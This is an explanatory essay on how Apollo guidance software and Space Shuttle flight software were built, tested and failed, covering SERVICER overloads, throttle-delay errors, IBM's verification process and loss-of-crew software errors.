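If SERVICER runs out of time just before it sends steering commands to the autopilot, the next SERVICER usually runs first and the old one waits. With a large overload, waiting copies soon fill the memory, which triggers the alarm and a restart that discards most of them. With a slight overload, a few copies can wait for a long time without filling the memory. When the computer next has spare time, an old copy finishes and sends commands that were right for an earlier part of the descent.

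Klumpp found a narrow range, beginning at a loss of about 8 percent, in which old jobs could accumulate through the entire visibility phase. The lunar module could then suddenly pitch back to around 45 degrees, leaving the crew three or four seconds to recognize the error and switch to Attitude Hold before the spacecraft reached the wrong attitude. In this respect a slight overload was worse than a large one, because no alarm warned the crew and no restart removed the old jobs.

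A restart in the visibility phase could also leave two SERVICERs to run, a new one and the interrupted one, which had a waypoint in the middle of the throttle routine. The new one always ran first. If computing time remained short, the old one could still be waiting when the crew entered the final phase, where the first pass had less computing to do and left time for the old one to run. By then, other code had overwritten the address the old one needed to find its next instruction. The program would jump to an unpredictable place, which happened in simulations and could have "almost any imaginable consequence".

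The example of X shows what had gone wrong, because its waypoint is safe only if nothing else changes NEW_X before the program copies it. The flight software had very little erasable memory and reused it constantly, so a leftover job could resume at the right place in the program but with the wrong data in memory.

Klumpp's remedy was to switch to Attitude Hold at least ten seconds before the final phase, so that old jobs could finish without sending steering commands. There could be up to four of these jobs, and about one would finish every two seconds. Armstrong had happened to allow 12 seconds on Apollo 11, after three restarts in the visibility phase. That interval may not have prevented a disaster, because Klumpp studied the Apollo 13 programs and his memo does not establish that the Apollo 11 program would have failed in the same way.

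The evidence supports a narrower claim than Martin's, that restart protection kept guidance working long enough for Armstrong to take over. It did not make the computer safe under every overload, and Klumpp later found cases that the smooth landing could not have revealed.

### Corrections for later flights

Besides stopping the radar counters, the laboratory reduced the computer's ordinary work. The command for accepting radar data now also displayed the altitude difference, so the crew no longer needed Verb 16 Noun 68 for that step. The programmers moved the job that refreshed the display into SERVICER, which left one fewer job competing for memory.

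Other corrections addressed how the fault had gone unnoticed. The laboratory considered adding the false radar pulses to its digital simulator and told NASA that a simulator with them would have exposed the overload before the flight. It also set up a board to approve simulator changes and planned "what if" sessions between hardware and software engineers.

Data from Apollo 12 suggested that its counters took no more than about 2 percent of the computer's time, with an uncertainty of another 2 percent. Klumpp therefore considered a loss above 4 percent extremely unlikely on later flights, though he conceded that there might be unknown causes.

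For Apollo 13, the programmers could have corrected SERVICER itself, which would have prevented duplicate jobs in every phase of powered flight, but there was not enough time to retest all the affected programs. They also judged that the correction was more likely to introduce a new error than such a large loss of time was to occur in the old programs. So they changed only the final phase, making the computer skip an occasional round of guidance if it fell behind. At a loss of 12 percent, this happened about once every six seconds.

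The change removed a fault found in simulations of an earlier version of the program, in which an overload during the final phase had produced calculated thrusts ranging from below zero to about 60 times what the engine could deliver. But the visibility phase still had the weakness that Klumpp had described, and he knew of no acceptable way for a crew to avoid it. Apollo 13 never attempted its landing, so it did not test the new program on the Moon.

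The more complete solution, which never flew, was a variable guidance cycle that the programmers called "variable SERVICER". It would have left no old copies of SERVICER to send late commands. The programmers only had to measure the actual interval between cycles and use it in a few calculations, although some engineers had feared that the fixed two-second interval was too deeply built into the software to remove.

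Later flights still needed more computing time because the landing radar routines had to account for the terrain at more difficult sites. Robert Covelli, another programmer, freed that time by having the computer read the radar and the accelerometers at the same moment. Apollo 15, 16 and 17 landed with his change and the old two-second cycle.

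## How the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory built and tested the Apollo software

Workers wove each finished program into the computer's wire memory, so the laboratory had to release it three to four months before launch, according to its final report on the software, *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (Johnson and Giller, 1971). That deadline left the programmers no time to retest a corrected SERVICER for Apollo 13. Apollo 9, 10 and 11 launched about two months apart in 1969, so the programmers normally had to finish one program before the previous crew had flown theirs.

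### From afterthought to managed project

The laboratory won the Apollo guidance contract in August 1961 without competition, partly because of its work on the Polaris missile. Software got little attention at first, and the general feeling was that "Hal will take care of it", meaning Hal Laning. The programmers also had no definite mission to work from until July 1962, when NASA chose to send a separate lander down from lunar orbit. According to Johnson and Giller, the software depended on that choice, unlike most of the guidance hardware.

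At first the laboratory employed no specialist programmers. It expected a small group of engineers to learn programming and carry their own ideas from the first equations through to the flight. This approach stopped working as the programs grew, and the managers found they had badly underestimated the testing. NASA added more work by moving the autopilot, which Honeywell had been developing as a separate analog device, into the guidance computer. The laboratory was developing at least five flight and test programs at once in 1966, and six in 1967.

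By then the programs no longer fitted in the fixed memory. NASA and the laboratory held three meetings, in May 1966, January 1967 and August 1967, to cut nonessential routines. The staff called these the "Black Friday" meetings, which became emotional because people disagreed about what was essential.

Erasable memory was even scarcer. At one point a committee ruled on every request for a single word or bit. Apollo 8's command module program flew with 15 unused words of erasable memory, and Apollo 10's lunar module program with 5. To fit everything in, the programmers had routines use the same words at different times. This created the danger Klumpp later found, that a leftover job could resume after other code had overwritten its data.

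Managers also struggled to predict when a program would be ready. They could not list all the necessary pieces in advance or tell which few would hold up the rest. Programmers with early deadlines tended to work toward the final one instead. News of a delay moved slowly up the management line because each person first tried to find out whether it was as bad as it sounded. Johnson and Giller say that experience reduced these problems but never quite removed them.

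NASA responded by becoming more involved in decisions. From 1967, Bill Tindall, a NASA manager in Houston, led a series of Data Priority meetings. They brought together astronauts, flight controllers, software specialists and contractors, along with people with the authority to settle arguments on the spot. The group went through each mission phase by phase and decided which data the crew and controllers would rely on, and what they would use if those data failed. Late in 1967, NASA also sent a "Tiger Team" to Cambridge for several days to settle how the rendezvous displays should work. A second team, which became known as the "Pussycat" team, found that most of the important decisions had already been made.

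A Software Control Board, run by NASA and including members from the laboratory, approved each formal change. A second board inside the laboratory checked that the programs followed those decisions. The boards' effect is hard to separate from that of repetition, because by the time of the landings, writing a new specification mostly meant recording changes to the previous one.

### From equations to woven wire

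The lunar module program on Apollo 11 was revision 99 of LUMINARY. Its ancestors included SUNBURST, which flew on Apollo 5, and SUNDANCE, which flew on Apollo 9.

Its landing guidance began as equations by Allan Klumpp, who built on earlier work by George Cherry. The computer had an estimate of the spacecraft's current position **r** and velocity **v**. It had to bring the spacecraft to a target position **r**ₜ and velocity **v**ₜ in *t* seconds, with a chosen acceleration **a**ₜ at the end. If the acceleration follows a quadratic curve over that time, the acceleration needed now is

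**a** = **a**ₜ − 6(**v** + **v**ₜ)/*t* + 12(**r**ₜ − **r**)/*t*²

The target acceleration determined the direction of the engine's thrust, and therefore whether the lunar module arrived upright. Each pass through SERVICER repeated the calculation with new measurements, so it could correct errors left by the previous one.

The next step was a specification called the Guidance System Operations Plan. It was one small volume for the first flight program but later grew to six volumes for each program. One volume laid out the software's logic, and another listed the spacecraft properties that the programmers and simulator builders were to assume. NASA had to approve the plan and any change to it.

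Programmers wrote the vector calculations in Interpretive, a slow language that ran on an interpreter by Charles Muntz. For faster code, they used an assembly language that Hugh Blair-Smith created, which had about 40 operations. The printed listing of a complete program was typically about six inches thick.

Hundreds of people submitted changes to this code, according to Margaret Hamilton, who led the team that combined it into finished programs. In *What the Errors Tell Us*, Hamilton (2018) describes an "assembly control supervisor" for each spacecraft on each mission, who read every official release and interim update, looking for broken coding rules and pieces that did not fit together. The team called this the Augekugel, or eyeball, method.

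The laboratory divided its testing into six levels.

| Level | What the laboratory tested |
|---|---|
| 1 | The equations, written in a general-purpose language before anyone wrote the flight code |
| 2 | Each block of flight code, compared with the results from level 1 |
| 3 | Complete programs, with each tested path traced on a master copy of the specification |
| 4 | Sequences of programs that a crew might use, including conflicts over memory and time |
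| 5 | All the level 3 and 4 tests again, on the version released for manufacture |
| 6 | The planned flight, with typical and unusually large errors in the equipment and the navigation data |

The laboratory released a program for weaving at the end of level 4, so errors found in the last two levels were expensive to correct.

Much of this testing took place on the All-Digital Simulator, which ran on a large general-purpose computer. One part imitated the Apollo computer instruction by instruction, with the same timing and rounding errors. Another part simulated the engine, the sensors, gravity and the spacecraft's motion. It calculated with 64-bit numbers, while a single word in the Apollo computer held 15 bits. A programmer could therefore compare values such as the altitude calculated by the flight program with the "true" altitude in the simulation. Each run was exactly repeatable, so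 any difference between two runs had to come from a change the programmer had made. After making a correction, the programmer could also resume a long run from a saved point.

The Hybrid Simulator, on which the programmers had pressed the restart button at random, let a person take part in the simulation. It had a real Apollo computer, mock cockpits, and analog computers for effects too fast to simulate digitally in real time, such as the bending of the spacecraft. Erasable memory replaced the woven-wire memory, so engineers could load a new version of the software quickly. The simulator's results varied slightly from run to run, which made it better for checking logic and crew procedures than for measuring small errors.

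NASA relied on these machines because it had little time or money for development flights and because each mission had to succeed. Gilbert says in *Apollo Experience Report* that they proved "unexpectedly important" in developing and verifying the software.

Once the laboratory released a program, workers wove it into *rope memory*, in which a wire stored a 1 if it passed through a magnetic core and a 0 if it went around. Astronauts, NASA and the laboratory's staff kept suggesting improvements right up to launch, but the weaving gave everyone a firm reason to stop changing the program. It also meant that known weaknesses stayed in, as in the SERVICER case. After the weaving, the crew and the ground could alter only the erasable memory, by keyboard or radio.

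### Credit for the software

Laning designed the Executive and the Waitlist. Klumpp designed the landing guidance, and Don Eyles wrote much of the landing code, including the throttle routine. Hamilton's team was responsible for the systems software that both spacecraft shared, and for the code that connected the phases of a mission.

Credit is harder to assign for the software's behavior during the Apollo 11 alarms. Hamilton describes priority scheduling, restarts and the emergency "priority displays" as parts of one design for detecting and recovering from errors. She does not claim to have invented the scheduler, but she does not mention Laning either, so a reader could easily credit her team with his work. The two accounts are consistent if her team built the displays and recovery programs on top of his scheduler.

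Her description of the landing is less reliable. She writes that the 1201 and 1202 alarms interrupted the crew's normal displays and alerted them to put the radar switch in the right position. But Aldrin had to key in a request to see the code, and nobody connected the alarms with the switch until after the landing. The software had several levels of display, and Johnson and Giller confirm that alarms could take over from less urgent ones. However, the crew could not have learned about the switch from the display, because an overload alarm did not show what was using up the computer's time.

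### Errors found by reading

After the landings, Hamilton and her colleagues studied the errors made during the Apollo work, with initial funding from NASA and the Department of Defense. They sorted the errors partly by what step would have prevented each one. In *Apollo Guidance Computer Activities*, Hamilton reports that 73 percent were *interface errors*, which she defines as conflicts over data, timing or priority, within the software or between it and something else, such as the hardware or the crew. She also reports that the team found 44 percent of all the errors, including some interface errors, by the Augekugel method.

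These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of errors they are based on, and the definition of an interface error is very broad. Hamilton also had a commercial interest in the result, because she went on to found a company that promised its method would prevent this kind of error. In her 2018 article, she wrote that interface errors make up "at least 75%" of all errors, apparently in systems generally.

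An engineer named Norton read through the assembly code and wrote out the equations it actually carried out. His documents served as a handbook to the software, and their distribution list grew from 33 copies to 198. In Hamilton's judgment, reported in Air & Space Magazine's *Practicing Safe Software*, Norton found more errors this way than all the testing did. Reading the code like this could reveal mistakes in cases nobody had thought to test.

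Hamilton also writes that no software errors were known to have occurred in flight on any Apollo mission. I-Connect007's *Behind the Scenes of the Apollo Mission at MIT* quotes David Scott, who used the computer on two missions, as saying "We never had a failure". Two problems with the lunar module's descent engine make Hamilton's claim hard to accept as it stands.

### The engine shutdown on Apollo 5

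The first problem occurred on Apollo 5, when the descent engine shut down early during its first firing in space. The burn should have lasted about 38 seconds.

Eyles later traced the slow build-up of thrust to the late arming of the engine, although published accounts had blamed fuel tanks that were only partly pressurized. Arming the engine late was a sensible precaution, because the propellants ignited on contact with each other and fuel leaking through the suspect valve too soon could have caused an explosion. However, the programmers should have been told about the late arming, and nobody told them.

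Johnson and Giller describe a general difficulty in getting current data about the spacecraft. Each major contractor had a liaison officer who was supposed to pass on data about its part. But engineers did not like to release figures officially while they were still testing, so the laboratory's programmers began telephoning their counterparts directly. The programmers kept a "Data Book" that separated official figures from those they had heard in conversation.

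The calls often produced newer information than the official channel, but the programmer had to know what to ask. He had little reason to call about the arming procedure shortly before launch unless he suspected that it had changed.

### The throttle that was barely stable

On Apollo 11 and 12, the information about how quickly the engine responded to throttle changes was wrong. The throttle routine compared the acceleration commanded by guidance with the acceleration just measured. It multiplied the difference by the spacecraft's mass to get the required change in thrust.

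However, the accelerometers recorded only the total change in velocity since the last reading. If the computer changed the throttle partway through that interval, the measurement captured only part of the effect. The routine had to add the missing part, or it would order some of the same change again. The missing part depended on when the computer had sent the command and how long the engine took to respond.

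Eyles tested the routine on a simulation that used the 0.3-second delay given in the interface document. Without correction for the delay, the thrust oscillated after a large change. Correcting for 0.1 seconds reduced the oscillation, and correcting for 0.2 almost eliminated it. He saw no need to go further, so he left the value at 0.2. Klumpp thought this was wrong, but he didn't insist on 0.3, because he wanted his colleagues to make small decisions for themselves.

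Both numbers were too high. The engine's performance had been improved, and nobody had updated the document. The real delay was about 0.075 seconds.

Suppose the computer raised the thrust by 1,000 pounds during a two-second interval. By correcting for 0.2 seconds instead of 0.075, the routine would overestimate the current thrust by

1,000 × (0.2 − 0.075) / 2 ≈ 63 pounds

It would then set the next thrust about 63 pounds too low. With the documented figure of 0.3, the error would have been about 113 pounds.

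Clint Tillman of Grumman discovered the problem after Apollo 12, when he saw the thrust vary by about 5 percent in simulated landings. He checked the data from the two real landings and found the much larger swings of about 25 percent. Klumpp found that one cause was the position of the accelerometers, which sat about four feet in front of the spacecraft's center of mass. When the spacecraft pitched quickly, the accelerometers moved up or down, and the computer wrongly registered this as a change in the spacecraft's vertical speed. This error set off the thrust swings but did not fully explain their size. The incorrect delay explained why they did not die away faster.

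Klumpp's analysis also showed that if Eyles had used the documented 0.3 seconds, the throttle would have been unstable, with each swing larger than the last until the engine was jumping between its lowest and highest thrust. Eyles concludes that the "correct" number would have forced Apollo 11 to abort.

The simple calculation above does not confirm this. Even at 0.3 seconds, the error is only about 11 percent of the change that caused it. If guidance kept commanding the same thrust, the errors would soon disappear. For the swings to grow, something else must have reinforced them, perhaps the way guidance adjusted its thrust commands in response to the same measurements. Testing Klumpp's result would require a model of the whole system.

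J. A. Sorensen of Bellcomm, a company that advised NASA, also independently concluded that the engine's real delay was shorter than the programmers had assumed. This supports Klumpp's explanation of the swings seen in flight, but it does not show whether 0.3 seconds would have made them grow. That claim is plausible, given how large the swings already were at 0.2 seconds, but it is not settled, and Eyles himself has asked for someone with no personal stake to re-examine it.

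More testing of the same kind would not have caught the mistake, because the simulation contained the same wrong delay as the document. The simulators could only test the software against the spacecraft described in the laboratory's documents, so data from the real engine were needed to show that the description was out of date. An incomplete interface document also led to the radar fault on Apollo 11.

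Hamilton's claim of no known errors in flight is consistent with these cases only if bad information from outside doesn't count as a software error. But her own definition of an interface error includes conflicts between software and hardware, and both engine problems fit it. The throttle code also differed from its documentation, because Eyles used 0.2 instead of 0.3, which happened to be safer.

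### The false abort signal on Apollo 14

The programmers had learned to distrust the signals the computer used to determine the position of a switch or an antenna. Shortly before Apollo 11's descent, the computer had displayed a warning that the landing radar antenna was in the wrong position. The crew found the switches correctly set but moved them back and forth anyway, and the warning cleared.

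A more serious fault occurred on Apollo 14, when the lunar module's abort switch began sending a false signal before Alan Shepard and Ed Mitchell were due to land. The same signal during the descent could have made the computer abandon the landing.

Eyles had written the code that monitored the switch. He could not change that code, which was in the rope, but it relied on values in erasable memory. He devised changes to a few of these values that would make the monitor behave as if an abort were already in progress and ignore the signal. Further changes restored the values the landing needed, so that guidance could continue normally.

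Houston radioed the procedure to the crew, who entered it without a mistake in 61 keystrokes, and the landing went ahead. With the workaround in place, the monitor would presumably have ignored a real press of the switch as well as the false signal.

This answer depended on knowing exactly which values the monitor used and what else changing them would affect, so the earlier tests could not have supplied it. The person who had written the code was still at the laboratory, and he could work out a change small enough for the crew to enter by hand. The programmers later prepared similar fixes in advance. These "erasable memory programs" were short pieces of code that a crew could load into unused working memory if certain equipment failed. Eyles spent several days testing some of them on the simulator at Cape Canaveral around the launch of Apollo 17.

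## Error prevention in the Shuttle's primary software

Apollo's programs were woven into memory, but the Shuttle's software was on tape, so NASA could correct and extend it between flights, as it did for 30 years. Each change could also introduce an error. For *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (1984), Spector and Gifford interviewed the IBM managers in Houston responsible for the software. One of them, Tony Macina, said that programmers under schedule pressure write code quickly and fix it later, which always costs more. Constantly changing requirements had pushed IBM into working that way before the first flight. The managers came to believe it was cheaper to prevent errors through careful design and coding than to fix them later.

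### One change from request to flight

NASA released a new version of the software about once a year. The National Research Council reported that each version took up to 28 months to develop and test, so work on several versions overlapped. The table shows how one change moved through the process as of the early 1990s.

| Step | What happened | Who could send the change back |
|---|---|---|
| Change request | NASA's software control board weighed the request and made a recommendation to a higher board | Either board |
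| Requirements | NASA and IBM agreed in writing what the code had to do, and inspectors looked for gaps | NASA or IBM |
| Design and code | Colleagues inspected the design, then the code | The inspectors |
| Unit test | Developers ran the changed module and took every decision in it both ways | The developers |
| IBM verification | A separate team read the code and tested it in a simulated Shuttle | The verification team |
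| Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory | NASA and its contractors ran the software with the Shuttle's other hardware | Anyone who found an error, through the control board |
| Shuttle Mission Simulator | Astronauts trained with the software, often on simulated failures | Crews and trainers, through the control board |
| Mission constants | Another contractor added the data for one flight and tested the result | The contractor, through the control board |
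| Flight readiness | A software manager certified that the software would not endanger the Shuttle | The manager, by refusing to sign |

After IBM delivered the software, few people could stop a change on their own authority. Anyone in NASA or its contractors could file a discrepancy report, the formal record of an error. The control board then decided whether IBM should correct the error or NASA should accept the risk of flying with it. NASA's safety office in Houston had a vote on the board.

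IBM also argued against some changes. Two astronauts could use the same display at once on separate screens, which might break the synchronization of the four computers. NASA wanted protection against this, but adding it would have required a major redesign of software that had been stable for five or six flights. IBM considered the redesign riskier than relying on the crew to coordinate, and NASA agreed.

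The requirements for an approved change were very detailed. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes a change that let the Shuttle navigate by GPS satellites. The change affected 6,366 lines of code, about 1.5 percent of the program, and its specification ran to 2,500 pages.

IBM's developers and verifiers reported to different senior managers. In the early 1980s there were about 100 developers and 80 verifiers, and the verifiers worked as if nobody had tested the software. They studied the requirements and planned their tests before they looked at the code, so that the programmer's interpretation would not influence theirs. Then they read the code and added more tests. The developers tried to fix every error before the verifiers could find it. According to Fishman, the group eventually caught 85 percent of its errors before formal testing began.

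Jack Clemons, who managed both groups from 1982, compared a verification department that only ran tests with three that also read the code. Those three found many more errors per person, over half of them by reading. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the departments were checking different kinds of software, but Hamilton had reached a similar judgment about Norton's reading of the Apollo code.

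Reading was also attractive because testing time was scarce. IBM tested the software on real flight computers connected to mainframes that simulated the rest of the Shuttle. Before the first flight, the equipment could run only three single-computer tests at once, or one test with three computers. Orr had three hours each weekend for a test that took 18 hours, so each run took six or seven weeks. Testing capacity remained limited until 1991.

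For the first flight, about 50 people spent two years testing guidance, navigation and control, and built about 1,000 test cases. IBM could not repeat them all for every later flight, so it concentrated on what had changed. A program compared the old and new code, and an analyst had to match every difference to an approved request or report. The analyst then made sure someone tested the change and the code around it.

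This method was less suited to errors that built up over many changes. In July 1984, engineers found that two software modules could run in the same 40-millisecond cycle and delay one of a pair of commands, "arm" and "fire". The commands went to the device that separated the boosters and the external tank from the orbiter. Orr attributes the error to the accumulation of changes since the first flight and puts the chance of the delay at one in six. Engineers first believed the device would work despite the delay. A hardware test in late August showed it would not, and NASA halted the launch hours before liftoff. The mission flew on August 30 with corrected software.

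### Constants for each mission

Between flights, IBM preferred to change data instead of code. The software had 8,000 to 10,000 adjustable values for things like the vehicle's weight and the expected atmosphere. A typical flight needed new values in 800 to 1,000 words of memory. NASA supplied the first set six months before launch and updated about a tenth of it some ten weeks before launch.

The managers believed that code tested with a wide range of values needed very little further testing when the values changed. They still simulated the ascent, aborts and return for each flight. IBM also wrote a program that placed payload data in the computer's memory and assigned a separate group to write one that reconstructed the original data from memory. If the reconstructed data differed from the original, at least one program was wrong or the groups had interpreted the data differently.

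Even so, constants caused serious problems. One was the unit mistake of 1982 (Orr's report 50788), in which nobody converted the new limit for the emergency propellant dump into the units the code expected. The code could pass a line-by-line inspection and still go wrong when it received the value. IBM had released this very simple change untested. The error occurred every time, so one test of the dump would have exposed it. Switching to the backup software would not have saved the vehicle, because the error left the small jets that controlled its attitude without fuel.

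A new constant could also expose an old mistake. In March 1987, guidance failed while a crew was practicing an abort to a landing site across the Atlantic. The mistake dated from the software for the fifth flight, in 1982, but no earlier set of constants had allowed the faulty code to run. This weakens the managers' argument that thoroughly tested code needs little retesting when only its data change. The National Research Council did not examine how NASA chose, controlled and tested the constants, so its favorable judgment of the software process does not extend to them.

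### The rule for every error

Programmers usually treat an error as finished once they have corrected it. At IBM, the correction was only the first of four steps. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) lists them, based on a talk by the group's technical manager, Ted Keller:

1. Correct the error.
2. Find its root cause.
3. Change the part of the process that let it escape earlier detection.
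4. Search the rest of the software for similar errors.

Keller gave Fishman an example from the Shuttle's robot arm. During crew training, the arm stopped moving as its wrist approached a full turn. A rounding error had produced an angle slightly beyond a complete rotation, which the software treated as impossible. The fault was not critical, but the programmers searched for the same calculation elsewhere and found it in eight places. It was harmless in seven, but in the eighth it could have disturbed the aim of the main antenna and cut off communication with the ground at a critical time.

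Searches like this relied on two large databases. One recorded the history of every line of code, including when and why it had changed and which specification called for the change. The other recorded every known error, including how it got into the program, who found it and what they were doing at the time, and why each earlier check had missed it. The group also used these records to predict how many errors a new version should contain, and the programmers kept looking if they found too few.

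Complete records depended on people reporting their own mistakes, and the group did not punish programmers for errors. Several people reviewed each piece of code, so they shared responsibility for any errors they missed.

A better process prevents errors only in the code people write with it, and much of the Shuttle software dated from before the first flight, when inspections were less strict. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* therefore lists removing all errors left by "prior execution of a flawed process" among the project's goals. The best-known attempt to remove them began in 1981.

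### The lock-up of September 1981

When the four primary computers locked up during the simulated abort to Spain, they were running a routine that controlled propellant valves. The Shuttle had large engines for changing its orbit and small jets for controlling its attitude. The software could open an *interconnect* between their tanks to let the small jets burn the large engines' propellant, which helped the Shuttle get rid of that propellant during an abort.

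The valve routine was *multi-pass*, meaning it needed several passes through its code to finish one job. Between passes, it stored a number that determined which section of code would run next. In the simulation, the third main engine failed so soon after the second that the routine started again before it had finished setting itself up, and nothing reset the stored number.

Suppose such a routine has four sections and the stored number is 9. A safe program would reject the 9 and record an error. The Shuttle routine had no such check, so the computer jumped to an unrelated part of the software and began running instructions there.

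Those instructions eventually altered the word of memory that held the computer's place in the program and its interrupt settings. The altered word signaled an arithmetic overflow. The operating system logged the overflow and restored the same word, which immediately signaled the overflow again. This loop repeated every 345 microseconds, and no other program could run. A large X appeared on the crew's displays, and the crew switched to the backup after 10 seconds.

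In 1984, Clemons gave a slightly different account, in which the crew had stopped the routine during ascent and another part of the software called it again later. In both accounts, the error came from a number that nobody had reset. Orr's version is probably more reliable because it explains why the error appeared only when the engine failures were about a second apart.

### The search for similar errors

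IBM's managers noticed that three or four earlier errors had the same pattern, though with milder effects. All involved multi-pass routines that had stopped partway and then restarted incorrectly. The managers gave the reports to three employees who had recently left school and asked for a systematic way to find others. After about a week and a half, the three produced seven questions. Orr gives what appears to be the same list, which asked of each routine what makes it start and stop, and what happens while it is running if:

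- data that should stay constant change
- data used in a decision take an unexpected value
- the routine restarts before it has finished
- something ends it early
- it finishes later than expected
- it restarts after it has finished, normally or otherwise

The managers first tested the questions by asking a random group of programmers and analysts to examine a handful of modules, only some of which contained known errors of this kind. The group found every error and raised several false alarms.

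The whole organization then applied the questions to all the software and found about 35 suspected errors. In many cases, IBM had to ask people outside the company whether the conditions could occur. Seventeen proved to be real errors, and one of them was serious. If launch controllers paused the countdown and restarted it, one routine needed a signal from the ground to reset. IBM had wrongly assumed that the ground always sent this signal. Without it, the Shuttle would have lost its safety checks on the solid rocket boosters during ascent. IBM corrected the code before the second flight.

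### The error that the search missed

Clemons called the search "something of a success story", but it had missed an error in the same interconnect software. IBM found that error only in March 1986 and recorded it as report 63507.

The problem came from two kinds of abort. In an *intact abort*, the crew tries to bring the Shuttle safely to a runway or a lower orbit. In a *contingency abort*, more than one main engine has failed, and the aim is usually to hold the vehicle together until the crew can escape. The interconnect opened and closed the valves in a different order for each kind of abort, although the valves ended in the same positions. During a contingency abort, the order had to keep propellant available to the small jets throughout.

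If one engine failed and a second failed within 1.5 seconds after the software began setting the valves for an intact abort, a key value would change partway through the sequence. The computers would then command the jets to fire when no propellant could reach them. Other software would mark the jets as failed and stop using them. The Shuttle would lose roll control, and the backup could not restore it because the backup needed the same propellant.

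This was a *loss-of-crew error*, a software error that could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew if triggered. Orr lists 24 missions that flew with it. His list leaves out the seventh flight, probably by mistake, since the error was present on the flights before and after it.

The seven questions were sufficient to find the error. IBM's later analysis concluded that someone had probably examined the right variable in 1981 and wrongly dismissed the problem. The requirements for switching between the two kinds of abort were confusing, so the dangerous sequence could look impossible. IBM had rejected about half of the 35 suspected errors after considering whether their conditions could occur, and that judgment depended on the quality of the requirements. Later testing was unlikely to catch the error because trainers rarely simulated contingency aborts and the error occurred only with a precise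 delay between failures.

IBM's analysts recorded no gap in the process and blamed human error, which was somewhat at odds with the group's principle of blaming the process. Unclear requirements were also a weakness in the process, and IBM had already started inspecting requirements and asking about multi-pass code in its regular inspections. Those changes probably helped with new code, but they did not lead anyone to reconsider the answers from 1981. IBM found the error when programmers reviewed the code for a change connected with the Shuttle's new computers.

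The interconnect remained difficult. In 1987, programmers changed the logic to settle what should happen when a contingency abort followed an intact one. Each change was correct, but nobody had recognized a case that needed its own setup. This omission created another loss-of-crew error, which the avionics laboratory found before flight.

### A missing DO and END

IBM's developers found the error described in report 54961 in April 1986, after 14 missions had flown with it. The error involved a display that let the crew bypass or reset parts of the control-surface actuators. The crew entered two digits, one from 1 to 6 for the actuator and one from 1 to 4 for its channel. If they entered any other digits, the software was supposed to show an error message and stop.

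A simplified version of the intended code looks like this:

```
IF the entry is invalid THEN
    show the error message
ELSE DO
    clear the previous setting
    write the new setting at the position given by the entry
END
```

DO and END group the last two actions together, so both happen only if the entry is valid. Without them, ELSE in this example would apply only to the clearing step, and the computer would write the new setting even for an invalid entry. A programmer left them out of the real software. The computer showed the correct message but also used the invalid digits to calculate where to write in memory. It could overwrite data that the operating system needed, such as the addresses programs had to return to.

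The design flow chart included the DO and END, so an inspector comparing it with the code could have seen that the code lacked them. However, the ELSE section ran for two and a half pages and contained many other DO and END pairs.

The unit test ran the faulty path, but the testers recorded only data from inside the module, and all the damage was outside it. The separate verification team confirmed that the display and the actuators responded properly to valid and invalid entries. Nobody checked whether the software had also done anything it should not have.

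The risk in flight was small, because an astronaut had to enter an invalid number to trigger the error and crews seldom used this display during ascent or descent. The backup could also have taken over. Still, the case shows a limit of measuring a test by how much code it runs.

The National Research Council found that IBM had added explicit checks to its design and code reviews after they missed three serious errors. But in 1993 the inspectors still considered crew mistakes and hardware failures explicitly only when checking multi-pass code and how loops ended. IBM was good at looking for errors like those it had already found, but it usually added a new kind of error to the checklist only after one had appeared.

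### The Level 5 rating

The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, rates organizations from Level 1 to Level 5 on how well they control and improve their software work. Level 5 organizations use data about their own work to keep improving it. Fishman reported in 1996 that the Shuttle group was one of only four in the world at Level 5, while nearly 70 percent of organizations were at the two lowest levels.

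The rating is good evidence that the group followed a disciplined process. It is weaker evidence that the process produced safe software, because the institute had based its standards partly on watching this group. A high score was therefore to be expected and could not independently confirm that the standards measured the right things. The rating also applied to the organization and did not certify any particular version of the software.

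The process suited a program that changed a little at a time. United Space Alliance (2001), which later took over the software, described its verification methods as specialized for "relatively small changes" and had to work out how to test a large new capability. The group also depended on experienced people. IBM gave up the business in 1994, and *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* reports that workforce morale and stability suffered most between 1993 and 1998, as aerospace companies merged.

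## What a low error count says about the chance of failure

Much of the Shuttle software's fame comes from a few figures in Fishman's 1996 article. At the time, the latest three versions of the primary software, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, and the latest eleven had 17 errors in total. A commercial program of the same complexity would have had 5,000. Fishman called the software "bug-free" just before giving these counts. The counts are evidence of careful work, but they do not measure the chance that the software would destroy a Shuttle.

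### What the famous figures counted

Fishman names no source for the figures and does not define an error. The figures probably came from the error database of the programmers, who by then worked for Lockheed Martin. Fishman also writes that the programmers found 99.9 percent of their errors before delivering a version to NASA, so the one error in each version was presumably found after delivery. If the 99.9 percent is taken literally and that error was the remaining 0.1 percent, the programmers made about a thousand errors per version and caught the rest before delivery.

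An error rate needs a defined error count, amount of code and time period, according to a textbook chapter on software metrics published by InformIT. Fishman's figures are vague on all three.

The newest versions had been in use for the shortest time, so their error counts could only rise. Engineers took 25 years to find the 300 or more errors in the software at the time of the Challenger accident. Fishman's count also dates from the middle of the staff upheaval of 1993 to 1998, so it may be too early to show the upheaval's effect on the code.

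Most of the code in each version was old. One error in 420,000 lines is about 0.002 errors per thousand lines. But if a version changed only as much code as the GPS upgrade did, 6,366 lines, one error in the changed code is 0.16 per thousand lines, 66 times the rate. The commercial figure of 5,000 errors is about 12 per thousand lines. If that figure is sound, the Shuttle code still had far fewer errors per line.

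Fishman also doesn't say how serious an error had to be to count. Shuttle engineers graded errors by their worst possible effect, however unlikely. Severity 1 meant the possible loss of the vehicle or crew, severity 2 a threat to the mission's objectives, and severity 3 a problem that the crew could work around. Severities 4 and 5 covered minor mistakes in code or documents. A separate class, 1N, covered errors that could kill the crew only if somebody broke an established procedure or conditions exceeded the Shuttle's design requirements.

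NASA could also accept a known error by granting a waiver. The National Research Council counted 50 waivers against the primary software on STS-52, a 1992 flight, and three of them covered 1N errors. It also reported that 12 errors of severity 2, 3 or 4 had appeared during flights since 1981. Three of these had threatened the mission, though none had threatened the crew.

### Seven errors that could have killed a crew

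James Orr instead listed the errors that could have killed a crew and estimated how likely each was to occur.

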